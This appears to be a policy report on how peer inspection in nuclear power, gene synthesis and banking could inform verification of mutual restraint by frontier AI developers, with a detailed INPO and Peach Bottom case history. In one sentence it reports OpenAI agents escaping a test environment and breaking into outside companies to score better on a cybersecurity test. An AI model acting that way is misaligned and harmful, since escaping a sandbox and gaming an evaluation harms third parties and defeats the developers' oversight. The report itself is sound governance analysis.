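# What peer inspection in other industries shows about verifying restraint by AI developers

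## What peer inspection is, and what AI developers would need it to show

Peer inspection is the examination of a firm's conduct by staff of its competitors, or by a body that those competitors fund and run. A few dangerous industries use it, or something close to it. The best-known case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit members' plants and grade how their owners run them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of companies that make DNA to order, agree to screen each order and customer to prevent anyone from secretly buying the genes of a dangerous pathogen.

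AI companies now have a reason to study such schemes. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. It exercises restraint when it declines to train, use internally or release a system that it could, or when it does any of these things later or more slowly than it could. A developer that holds back falls behind any rival that does not, and another company may produce the dangerous system anyway.

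Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic had already loosened its own safety rules on similar reasoning. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). A conditional promise like this is worth little without observability, the degree to which others can tell from available evidence whether a member has kept a commitment.

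### How slowing down became a practical question in 2026

On 11 July 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. They demanded that the head of every major lab commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly did the same (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios described the labs' position after that summer as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

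The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on 28 July. The employees of frontier AI companies who signed it wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once.

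That is a request for government inspection more than for peer inspection. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further and wrote that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Support was broad but uneven. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, about 10% of the staff that LinkedIn listed for the company, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies. SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, was absent, and a scheme for mutual restraint is clearly incomplete if one frontier developer stays out.

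On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was not yet clear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

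ABC News, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a joint effort. The main competitor abroad is China. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, criticised Anthropic's June proposal for never mentioning China, because he thought a global pause was out of reach without it. In his September essay, Amodei did address China, arguing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Peer inspection among American firms could therefore support, at best, a slowdown of limited length, unless Chinese developers joined or another arrangement covered them.

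### Peer inspection and its neighbours

Three other ways of checking on a company are easy to confuse with peer inspection. In self-reporting, the company describes its own conduct. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its June publication that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But a rival that doubts either figure can't check it from the publication alone.

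A third-party audit is an examination by an outside body that is neither a competitor nor a government regulator. The non-profit evaluator METR does this kind of work. Amodei named it as a possible source of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In a government inspection, public officials do the examining. Amodei gave the example of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank's offices alongside its employees.

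Peer inspection differs from other kinds of inspection in who inspects and who pays. A competitor's engineer knows how the work is done and where a firm might cut corners, but also has a commercial interest in what the firm is building. A jointly funded body can put some distance between the inspector and the rival, though its members still control the budget. In September 2026, leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced AI models before deployment, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

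### Procedures, results and abstention

How well an inspector can do depends heavily on what the firm has promised. Some commitments are to follow a procedure, such as screening every DNA order or testing every AI model before release. Procedures leave traces in known places, so the inspector knows where to look. Suppose a DNA maker skips the check on one order in twenty. An inspector who draws 60 past orders at random will find at least one lapse about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 60 were screened is 0.95 to the power of 60, or roughly 5%. The firm might forge its records, so a careful inspector will also place test orders and watch people at work.

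Other commitments are to reach a result, such as fewer accidents. Outsiders can often count results without entering the building, but results depend partly on luck. When accidents are rare and severe, a clean record does little to distinguish a safer plant from a more dangerous one. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a severe accident each year has a 98% chance of going twenty years without one, and a plant that is ten times as dangerous still has an 82% chance.

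Other commitments are to abstain, for example from starting a particular training run. Most of what AI developers would want to know about one another is of this kind, and it is the hardest to observe. An inspector can confirm a procedure by going where it is carried out, but confirming abstention would mean checking every building the developer owns, rents or could borrow. If a developer has declared 50 data centres and is hiding a run in one of them, an inspector who visits ten at random has a 20% chance of visiting the right one. If the run is at a site the developer never declared, the chance is zero, even if the inspector visits all 50.

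Detecting training at a known site looks increasingly feasible technically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, separate from the chips, that picks out the regular rhythm of training from a site's power draw, even when the operator has declared that the site only runs finished models. A statistical test on the readings caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. However, somebody has to know about a site to install the meter there.

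In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) base their analysis of international AI agreements on the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the task into watching the facilities already under control, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips that nobody has declared. As the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for undeclared chips fails first. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

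Their figures also show that outsiders already know who owns most frontier AI chips. Of 20.2 million such chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites. This is fairly encouraging for checks on a handful of well-known American companies, since training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips and their owners are mostly on record. But knowing who owns the chips does not reveal what they are being used for. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose tamper-proof devices that would verify how chips are used. They expect checks to begin with the data centres of frontier labs, but say that other data centres would soon have to follow because of the worry that labs were running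 secret projects elsewhere.

Inspectors also need to know exactly what the developer has promised not to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking that chips are not carrying out large training runs, rather than banning dangerous development as such, because it holds that people understand the dangers too poorly to write that ban. Inspectors would first exclude hardware that could not support such a run, then verify how the remaining hardware is used. In effect, this turns a promise to abstain into a procedure of accounting for every capable chip. A promise to "slow down" would likewise need a numerical limit before an inspector could identify a breach.

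Nuclear arms control shows how demanding this kind of verification is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. After 1991, when inspectors uncovered an Iraqi weapons programme that routine checks on declared sites had missed, member states pressed the agency to look for undeclared activity too. The agency says it can give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared activity only if the country has accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 137 states met both conditions in 2024. The agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared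 activity.

Even the IAEA's favourable conclusion rests on an absence of evidence. According to the agency's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, it reaches this conclusion after completing its evaluations and finding no indication of diversion or of undeclared activity. How reliable the conclusion is depends on how widely the inspectors could look. AI developers would also need a conclusion sooner, since a rival that trains in secret for a few months may finish before a slow evaluation ends.

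Some forms of restraint are easier to verify than others. Release is public, so anyone can see whether a developer has kept a promise not to sell a model. Training happens out of public view, but on a large physical scale. Internal use may be the hardest to verify, because a company can use a finished model for its own research on the same chips, in the same buildings, that serve its customers. It is also the use that most worries the petition's signatories, who fear AI systems that help build their successors faster.

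### Four questions for each precedent

No other industry has inspected for exactly the kind of restraint that AI developers would need to verify. Nuclear operators mostly promise one another good practice and good results, and DNA makers promise to follow a procedure. Their experience can still show how competitors came to let one another inspect them and what they learned from it, provided we ask the same four questions about each case.

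1. **What could the inspectors see?** They may have had the run of the site, or only the records that the firm chose to hand over. For abstention, it matters just as much whether they could ask about places the firm had not mentioned.
2. **Who were they?** Staff from rival firms bring expertise, and they may go easy on a company whose people will inspect them next year. Permanent employees of a joint body have less to trade, but they depend on the members for their pay.
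3. **Who learned the result?** A confidential grade can help a plant manager to improve. It does nothing for a competitor who is deciding whether to keep up a costly pause, so a scheme that works well for safety could still fail to support restraint.
4. **What followed a bad result?** The firm might face nothing worse than an awkward conversation, or it might lose its membership or its insurance, or have to answer to a regulator. AI developers would always have one response available, which is to resume their own training, and that would end the restraint the inspections were meant to protect.

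## Theory: when rivals have reason to inspect each other and to comply

A company that lets a competitor's staff inspect it gives up time, risks exposing its secrets and may be told that its practice is poor. Firms mostly accept this when an accident at one company costs the others money. After Three Mile Island, INPO's founding chairman said US nuclear operators had realised that an event at any plant could affect all of them: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes him to explain how this kind of shared loss arises.

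Firms in one industry tend to use similar processes, so an accident at one is evidence about the rest. Regulators often write a single rule for all of them. When the US government could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. Nuclear liability law makes operators share the bill for a large accident at any one plant.

King, Lenox and Barnett called this problem the "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and any of them can damage, such as a fishery. An industry's reputation becomes a commons when outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so one firm's mistakes hurt them all. If outsiders could judge each firm on its own record, a careful firm would have much less reason to pay for inspecting its rivals.

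Barnett and King looked for this effect in share prices. For 92 accidents in the US chemical industry between 1980 and 2000, they measured how far other chemical firms' shares departed from their expected value over the next five days. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Afterwards it cost them about 1.1%. The loss became negligible once the industry launched a self-regulation scheme called Responsible Care. The study does not establish whether these small losses moved firms to act, and fear of another Bhopal probably mattered more.

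AI developers could share losses in the same way if one company's accident brought regulation or public anger down on all of them. But if one developer breaks a promise of restraint and trains in secret while the others wait, the others lose ground even if nothing goes wrong and the public never finds out. This competition gives developers a reason to want inspections, and nuclear operators mostly lacked that reason because regulation limited competition between utilities. It also gives developers more to gain by cheating than nuclear operators had.

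### Free riding, adverse selection and slackening

Suppose that five firms would each lose $2 billion from a serious accident at a rival, and that inspections lower the yearly chance of one from 5% to 3%. (The figures in this and all the worked examples below are illustrative.) The inspections are worth $40 million a year to each firm. If they cost $100 million a year in total, all five firms gain by paying $20 million each. But a firm that drops out saves its $20 million and keeps the benefit for as long as inspectors still visit its rivals. This is free riding, and if every firm reasons this way, none will fund the inspections.

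Small groups with one or two large members can partly overcome the free-rider problem. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a member with enough at stake will contribute more than its share. In the example, a firm that stood to lose $6 billion would gain $120 million a year from inspections, so it would rather fund the whole scheme than go without.

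That solution works less well for restraint. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose quality depends on the worst contributor rather than the average. A pause in AI training is an extreme case. If four developers stop and the fifth carries on, the frontier moves at the fifth developer's pace, and the other four cannot make up for it by sacrificing more. By contrast, if one nuclear operator had stayed out of INPO, the members' own plants would still have become safer.

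Unlike free riders, which stay outside a scheme, some firms damage it by joining. A scheme with weak checks tends to attract firms that want its good name without its costs, a problem called adverse selection. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance because a member that has a spill can point to the industry code as evidence that it was not negligent. That defence is most useful to the firms most likely to have a spill. Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, which for years relied on members to assess themselves.

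According to Barnett and King, membership is a trustworthy sign of quality only if joining is too burdensome to be worthwhile for bad firms but still attractive to good ones. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish firms individually. A signature on a joint statement about AI safety meets almost none of these conditions, because a developer that intends to cheat can sign as easily as one that doesn't.

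A firm can also join in good faith and later make less effort to comply. Once membership protects it from criticism, it has less reason to spend money on compliance. Economists call this moral hazard. A strict entrance test screens out bad applicants, but only repeated checks can catch members that slacken later. For example, a developer that passes an inspection in January could start a forbidden training run in February.

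### What Ostrom found in fisheries and forests

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had made and kept their own rules. Many economists had long assumed that people who shared a resource would ruin it unless the state took control or divided it into private property. Ostrom drew a set of design principles from the cases that lasted. Two of these principles concern inspection.

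Under one of Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, the people who monitor the resource and its users are themselves users, or answer to them. A fisherman who watches his neighbours' catch gains directly when he stops them from overfishing. Under another, penalties depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. A mild penalty for a first lapse allows for honest mistakes and gives the offender a reason to stay in the scheme, while the community can keep harsher measures for people who persist. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies that bear on Ostrom's principles and found them well supported.

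Her findings don't carry over automatically to industries that want to protect a reputation. Fish stocks recover only if people catch fewer fish, but good advertising can restore a reputation. Yue and Ingram point out in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that a scheme can therefore repair an industry's image without changing what its members do. Mutual restraint is closer to the fishery, because a developer that has stopped training wants to know whether its rivals have really stopped, and a good public impression is no use to it.

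Yue and Ingram also describe a case in which competitors did discipline one another. New York's banks founded a clearing house in 1853 to settle payments among themselves, and it came to act as their regulator. Depositors could not tell sound banks from weak ones, so a run on one could bring down others. The clearing house required members to report their condition every week, could audit their books at any moment if it heard a rumour, and could suspend or expel them.

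Expulsion was a real threat because, in a panic, members could borrow certificates from the clearing house and use them instead of cash to settle with other members. Membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, after allowing for differences in which banks joined. In the years when it regulated the market, the clearing house never had more than about 60 members, all in one city, and its bankers knew one another. During the panic of 1907, it refused to help the trust companies, which competed with banks but were not members, and the crisis grew significantly worse.

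### When a breach does not pay

Expulsion deters only if a member thinks the inspectors are likely to find out. For a firm that cares about nothing but money, a breach does not pay if:

**detection rate × penalty > gain from the breach**

Suppose a secret training run would earn a developer $1 billion. If inspections reveal one such run in ten, the penalty must exceed $10 billion to deter it, but if they reveal half, it need only exceed $2 billion. Better detection can therefore deter secret runs without a penalty too large for any industry body to collect.

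This assumes that the developer keeps its $1 billion even when inspectors catch it. If they catch it early enough to stop the run and eliminate the gain, the necessary penalty falls to $9 billion at 10% detection and $1 billion at 50%. Four independent inspections during the run, each with a 10% chance of catching the developer, have a combined chance of about 34%. If the developer would still keep its gain, these inspections reduce the necessary penalty from $10 billion to about $2.9 billion. In practice the visits would not be fully independent, because one team will often miss the same hiding place as another.

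Private schemes have trouble raising the penalty. Antitrust law often prevents an industry body from punishing its members, and a member can leave. Some chemical makers reportedly resigned from their trade association when it pressed them to do better (Nash 2002, *Industry Codes of Practice*). A voluntary body can take no more from a firm than membership is worth to that firm. If membership is worth $500 million, even certain detection will not deter a breach worth $1 billion.

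Outsiders can raise this limit. Nash contrasts the chemical makers with the chemical distributors, who buy from them and resell. The distributors' association made third-party checks compulsory and ended the membership of nine companies that refused an on-site review. Its members had a commercial reason to accept this, because the chemical makers were already auditing them, each in its own way, and could switch to other distributors. King and Lenox suggest more generally that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, to impose the penalties.

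The only penalty AI developers can always impose on a rival that trains in secret is to resume their own training, and that might not deter a rival that expects to finish its secret run first.

Managers rarely make this calculation. For *Motivating Management* (2005), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers of electroplating and chemical plants about why they complied with environmental law. The general effect of years of inspection and enforcement mattered far more to them than the threat of any particular penalty, and deterrence of every kind worried large firms less than small ones. The formula is best used as a test for the hard case, in which a firm has much to gain and is willing to calculate.

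### How far a clean report should reassure a rival

The detection rate also determines how much a competitor can infer when inspectors find nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Let *c* be the share of firms that cheat and *d* the detection rate, and assume that inspectors never accuse an honest firm. The probability that a firm with a clean report is cheating is then:

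**c(1 − d) / [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)]**

If 20 of 100 firms cheat and inspectors detect 90% of cheats, they catch 18. The other two pass, as do the 80 honest firms, so a firm with a clean report has a 2 in 82 chance of being a cheat, or about 2%. If inspectors detect only 30%, they catch six, and 14 of the 94 clean reports belong to cheats. A clean report then lowers the probability that a firm is cheating only from 20% to about 15%.

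A developer deciding whether to keep up a pause needs all its rivals to be honest. The table extends the example to four rivals that have all received clean reports, assuming each decides independently whether to cheat.

| Detection rate | Chance that a given rival is cheating | Chance that all four are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful inspection) | 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 15% | 52% |
| 90% | 2% | 91% |

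At a 30% detection rate, four clean reports give the developer only slightly better than even odds that nobody is cheating. If inspectors visit only declared sites, the first row also applies to runs at undeclared ones.

Only the breaches that inspectors report matter to a rival, and inspectors may report fewer than they find. If they find 90% of breaches but disclose only a third of those, the detection rate for outsiders is 30%. Confidentiality often persuades firms to let inspectors in, but it also keeps rivals from learning of some breaches.

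False alarms make large penalties harder to justify. Suppose 20 out of 100 firms cheat, and inspectors catch 30% of the cheats but also wrongly accuse 5% of the honest firms. They would accuse six cheats and four honest firms. Imposing a $10 billion penalty on that evidence would be reckless, and few firms would join a scheme that did so. This is another argument for Ostrom's graduated penalties, perhaps starting with just a second, more thorough inspection.

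### The dispute over whether penalties are needed

Some scholars think this account puts too much weight on punishment. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, argue that economists have largely ignored what self-regulation can do because they study individuals more than groups. They think an industry can develop its own morality, a shared sense of how a decent firm behaves. King and Lenox report that Nash and her colleague John Ehrenfeld also think other scholars overstate the need for formal penalties.

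King and Lenox describe how this might work. Shame is one mechanism, because a chief executive whose company is lagging will feel embarrassed in front of other chief executives, even in private. Managers may also come to want what the code requires, or learn better methods from one another. Laboratory work lends the idea some support. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports experiments in which people who shared a resource overused it less once they could talk to each other, although game theory predicts that talk without enforcement changes nothing.

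The field evidence gives less support to the idea that professional pride and peer pressure can make firms comply. In the years King and Lenox studied, Responsible Care relied on peer pressure and expelled nobody, and its members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical firms. Gunningham himself had identified weaknesses in the programme in *Policing Pollution* (1994) and called for outside oversight. INPO is the strongest example of professional pride and peer pressure at work, but it has had the backing of a government regulator that could shut a plant down, so its record can't show whether pride would have been enough without one.

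Shame might well work among frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and staff at several signed the same petition in July 2026. Yue and Ingram think informal pressure depends on a close-knit community of this sort, and doubt it can work in an industry of scattered multinationals. Learning from one another would help much less. A chemical plant that copies a better process may save money and cut pollution, but no technique a developer could learn from its rivals would make it profitable to leave its chips idle.

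The two camps disagree more about penalties than about inspection. Shaming a firm requires somebody to know what it did, so informal punishment depends on detection as much as a fine does. Sincere norms, by contrast, reduce the number of firms that cheat. If 5% of firms cheat instead of 20%, and inspection detects 30% of cheating, the chance that a firm with a clean report is cheating is under 4%. That is nearly as reassuring as a 90% detection rate in the original example. But a rival can't observe sincerity, and a company with billions at stake may not want to rely on it.

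### The numbers that theory cannot supply

Neither a formula nor an inspectorate's own record can establish its actual detection rate. If inspectors find breaches on three visits out of 100, they may have caught every breach, or three out of 30. Measuring the rate requires knowing about some breaches independently of the inspection. A scheme can plant some, as when an inspector sends a DNA maker a test order that the maker should refuse. It can also send two teams separately to the same sites. If each finds ten breaches and only five are on both lists, each team is catching roughly half, or fewer if some breaches are hidden well enough to escape both. A willing AI developer could hide a practice training run to test whether inspectors find it.

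Penalties are just as hard to estimate until a board of competitors imposes one, because executives have to guess whether it would expel a large member. The gain from cheating may be the least certain quantity. If a few months' lead in AI turned out to be worth $20 billion instead of $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $40 billion to deter cheating at a 50% detection rate.

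## Case history: how US nuclear operators inspect one another

US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to an accident at one company that threatened all the others. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but no clear warning from that incident had reached the crew.

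The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence (quoted in *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO). The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), would continue to enforce the legal minimum. The utilities' *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed a body that would set industry-wide benchmarks, evaluate plants independently and share operating experience among companies. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

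Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary, but every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). INPO wrote the part of the report that covers its own work, so that part is a better guide to INPO's procedure than to how well it works. INPO now has 22 members, whose dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million a year. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies, so the companies being inspected control the inspectors' pay.

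### How an evaluation works

Each plant receives a visit about every two years, and full peer reviews alternate with smaller visits. A full review brings 18 to 25 experts to the plant and follows the rules of WANO, INPO's international counterpart. A smaller visit has a basic team of four, and INPO adds more people if the plant has been doing badly.

INPO has about 305 permanent employees. About 70 more are on loan for 18 to 24 months, mostly from American operators. Loaned staff make up about a third of its technical workforce. INPO also expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. They bring recent experience of running a plant, and they take home ideas from the plants they visit.

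Before the main visit, the team studies the plant's data and watches its staff at a busy time, such as a refuelling shutdown. Evaluators also observe control room crews handling simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with written objectives in 15 areas, including maintenance, fire protection and the quality of leadership.

INPO keeps its field notes secret, but some from Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, are public because John Austin (1988), president of its operator, Philadelphia Electric, gave them to the NRC, which later released them. The notes show how closely the evaluators watch people at work. During a two-week visit in December 1985, they watched a shift handover. One supervisor who had just come on duty did not know whether a cooling pump had run the previous evening. Other staff were reading unauthorised material. On a follow-up visit in April 1986, an evaluator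 saw a technical adviser kick a control room operator behind the knee, so that his legs buckled. Neither of the supervisors responsible spoke to the adviser about it.

An inspector who only read the plant's records would have missed all of this. The team then turns its notes into formal findings. In 1985, for example, the evaluators concluded that operators needed to follow the handover procedure more closely, listed what had gone wrong and recommended regular checks. INPO calls such a finding an "area for improvement". According to INPO's executive vice president, Jeff Place, it describes how the plant's performance falls short of the standard and why (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

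The team presents its results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. It gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (the best) to 5. It may also pass on impressions it can't yet prove, so the company can deal with a problem before it affects performance. Evaluating the plant alone would miss problems that start at head office, so INPO also reviews each company's corporate management every six years, with a check about halfway through.

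INPO expects its members to fix every weakness it identifies, and checks that they have. Since 2014 it has also monitored plants between visits, using data that operators send every month. Each employee doing this work follows about six plants and talks regularly with their managers, who receive a written summary of INPO's view twice a quarter. Robert Willard, INPO's chief executive, said at a conference transcribed in NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026) that INPO no longer relied on looking at each plant every couple of years. Plants that worry INPO get more attention, and the worst need a recovery plan. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of plants were in the lightest category of monitoring in January 2026.

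Continuous monitoring makes it harder for a plant to let its standards slip after the inspectors leave. But the operators supply the data, so monitoring probably works best on equipment failures and lost output, which are hard to conceal, and less well on how a crew behaves at night.

### Why operators act on the findings

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its grades matter partly because other chief executives see them. At a closed session of INPO's annual conference, the chief executives see a ranking of performers from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The ranking relies on the embarrassment among equals that King and Lenox described.

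The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said that each operator was a hostage of the others. The main history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from that remark. Rees calls the operators' oversight of one another "communitarian regulation", and he thought that INPO's influence depended on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the background.

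Besides embarrassment, operators risk losing accreditation for their staff training programmes. INPO's evaluators review the training, and a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides every six years whether to renew each programme's accreditation. Five board members hear each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. They can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its own rule on training, which gives INPO's standards some legal weight.

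A poor INPO grade can cost a company money through its insurance, even if the NRC finds no violation. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' collective insurer, have instructed INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports. NEIL looks for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant, and INPO's results also affect the rates that members pay.

#### Paying for another company's accident

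The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, makes every operator share the cost of a large accident. A big plant carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators must pay a retrospective premium, charged only after the accident. Since October 2023 the maximum has been about $158 million per reactor for each accident, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

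A rough calculation suggests that this is only a minor reason for operators to inspect one another. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that triggers the full premium. The expected cost to the company with ten reactors is then about $1.6 million a year. If the roughly 95 US reactors shared INPO's budget equally, the same company would pay nearly $12 million in dues. Even if INPO eliminated the risk, the saving on premiums would not cover the dues.

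Operators have more to lose from the public reaction, since they need a "social license" to run their plants, as Place told Gallier. They also save money by avoiding shutdowns at their own plants. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, Place told Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). At that price, INPO would pay for itself by preventing 11 shutdowns a year across the country.

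#### The regulator in the background

INPO measures plants against standards of excellence, while the NRC enforces the law. The two exchange some data, and NRC staff can watch an INPO evaluation if the operator agrees. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it first tells the operator to report the violation. If the operator does not, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out, despite the confidentiality of its evaluations.

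INPO sometimes notices problems before the NRC does. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said at the 2026 conference that INPO had at times noticed a worrying trend at a plant that still met every legal requirement. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. Such cuts could undermine the arrangement, because operators have less reason to fear a bad grade from INPO if the NRC is less likely to follow it up.

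If a member does not respond, INPO takes increasingly serious steps, much like the graduated penalties that Ostrom found in lasting fisheries and forests. INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive, then if necessary to the member's board of directors. The member may have to appear before INPO's own board. The last step is suspension, but the unbroken membership of US operators suggests that INPO has never suspended one.

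These pressures are weaker on companies that do not yet have a plant to protect. Camacho reported that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Place told Gallier that developers wanted to protect their designs, and that INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements so it could talk to them. The start-ups resemble AI developers more than the utilities do, since they have valuable secrets and are racing one another to market.

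### Peach Bottom: three years of escalation

In January 1985, INPO told James Everett, Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, and Austin, its president and chief operating officer, that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. INPO brought the next evaluation forward, and in January 1986 it gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade.

The evaluators had recorded 431 shortcomings. At the exit meeting, the company's managers successfully challenged four or five items, and the discussion focused on those. Six days later, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that even if a fifth of the list were dropped, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more problems than most plants. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit to Peach Bottom and put only three others in the lowest category. Everett replied that his company accepted the need for significant improvement and would keep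 working until INPO rated the plant among the best.

INPO kept up the pressure in private. Pate met the two executives in April 1986, and a small team returned to the plant that month. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met Everett in November. By then INPO had completed another evaluation, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Less than five months after INPO delivered that better grade, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. In late 1986, Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's management about the operators' conduct, and after it did not improve, they told the NRC. The NRC learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and ordered the shutdown a week later (NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987)).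 In the company's investigation, people accused essentially every control room operator of sleeping or being inattentive at some point in the preceding months.

INPO had identified the underlying problem, weak supervision, more than two years before the shutdown, but it had not discovered that operators were sleeping. Crews were unlikely to sleep in front of visiting evaluators, and many of the problems occurred on the night shift. The General Electric engineers had worked alongside the crews for months and could take their concerns elsewhere when management ignored them.

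After the shutdown, INPO bypassed the executives and went to the company's board. In August 1987, Pate told a board committee that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that improvements were unlikely to last. In September, INPO graded the plant 5 again. At the exit meeting in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

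In early December, the company also refused to let INPO read the file from its own investigation into the sleeping. Pate telephoned Austin and insisted, and three days later one of INPO's managers went through about seven inches of documents. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and fights with rubber bands and paper balls. The problems were more serious and widespread than the company had told INPO.

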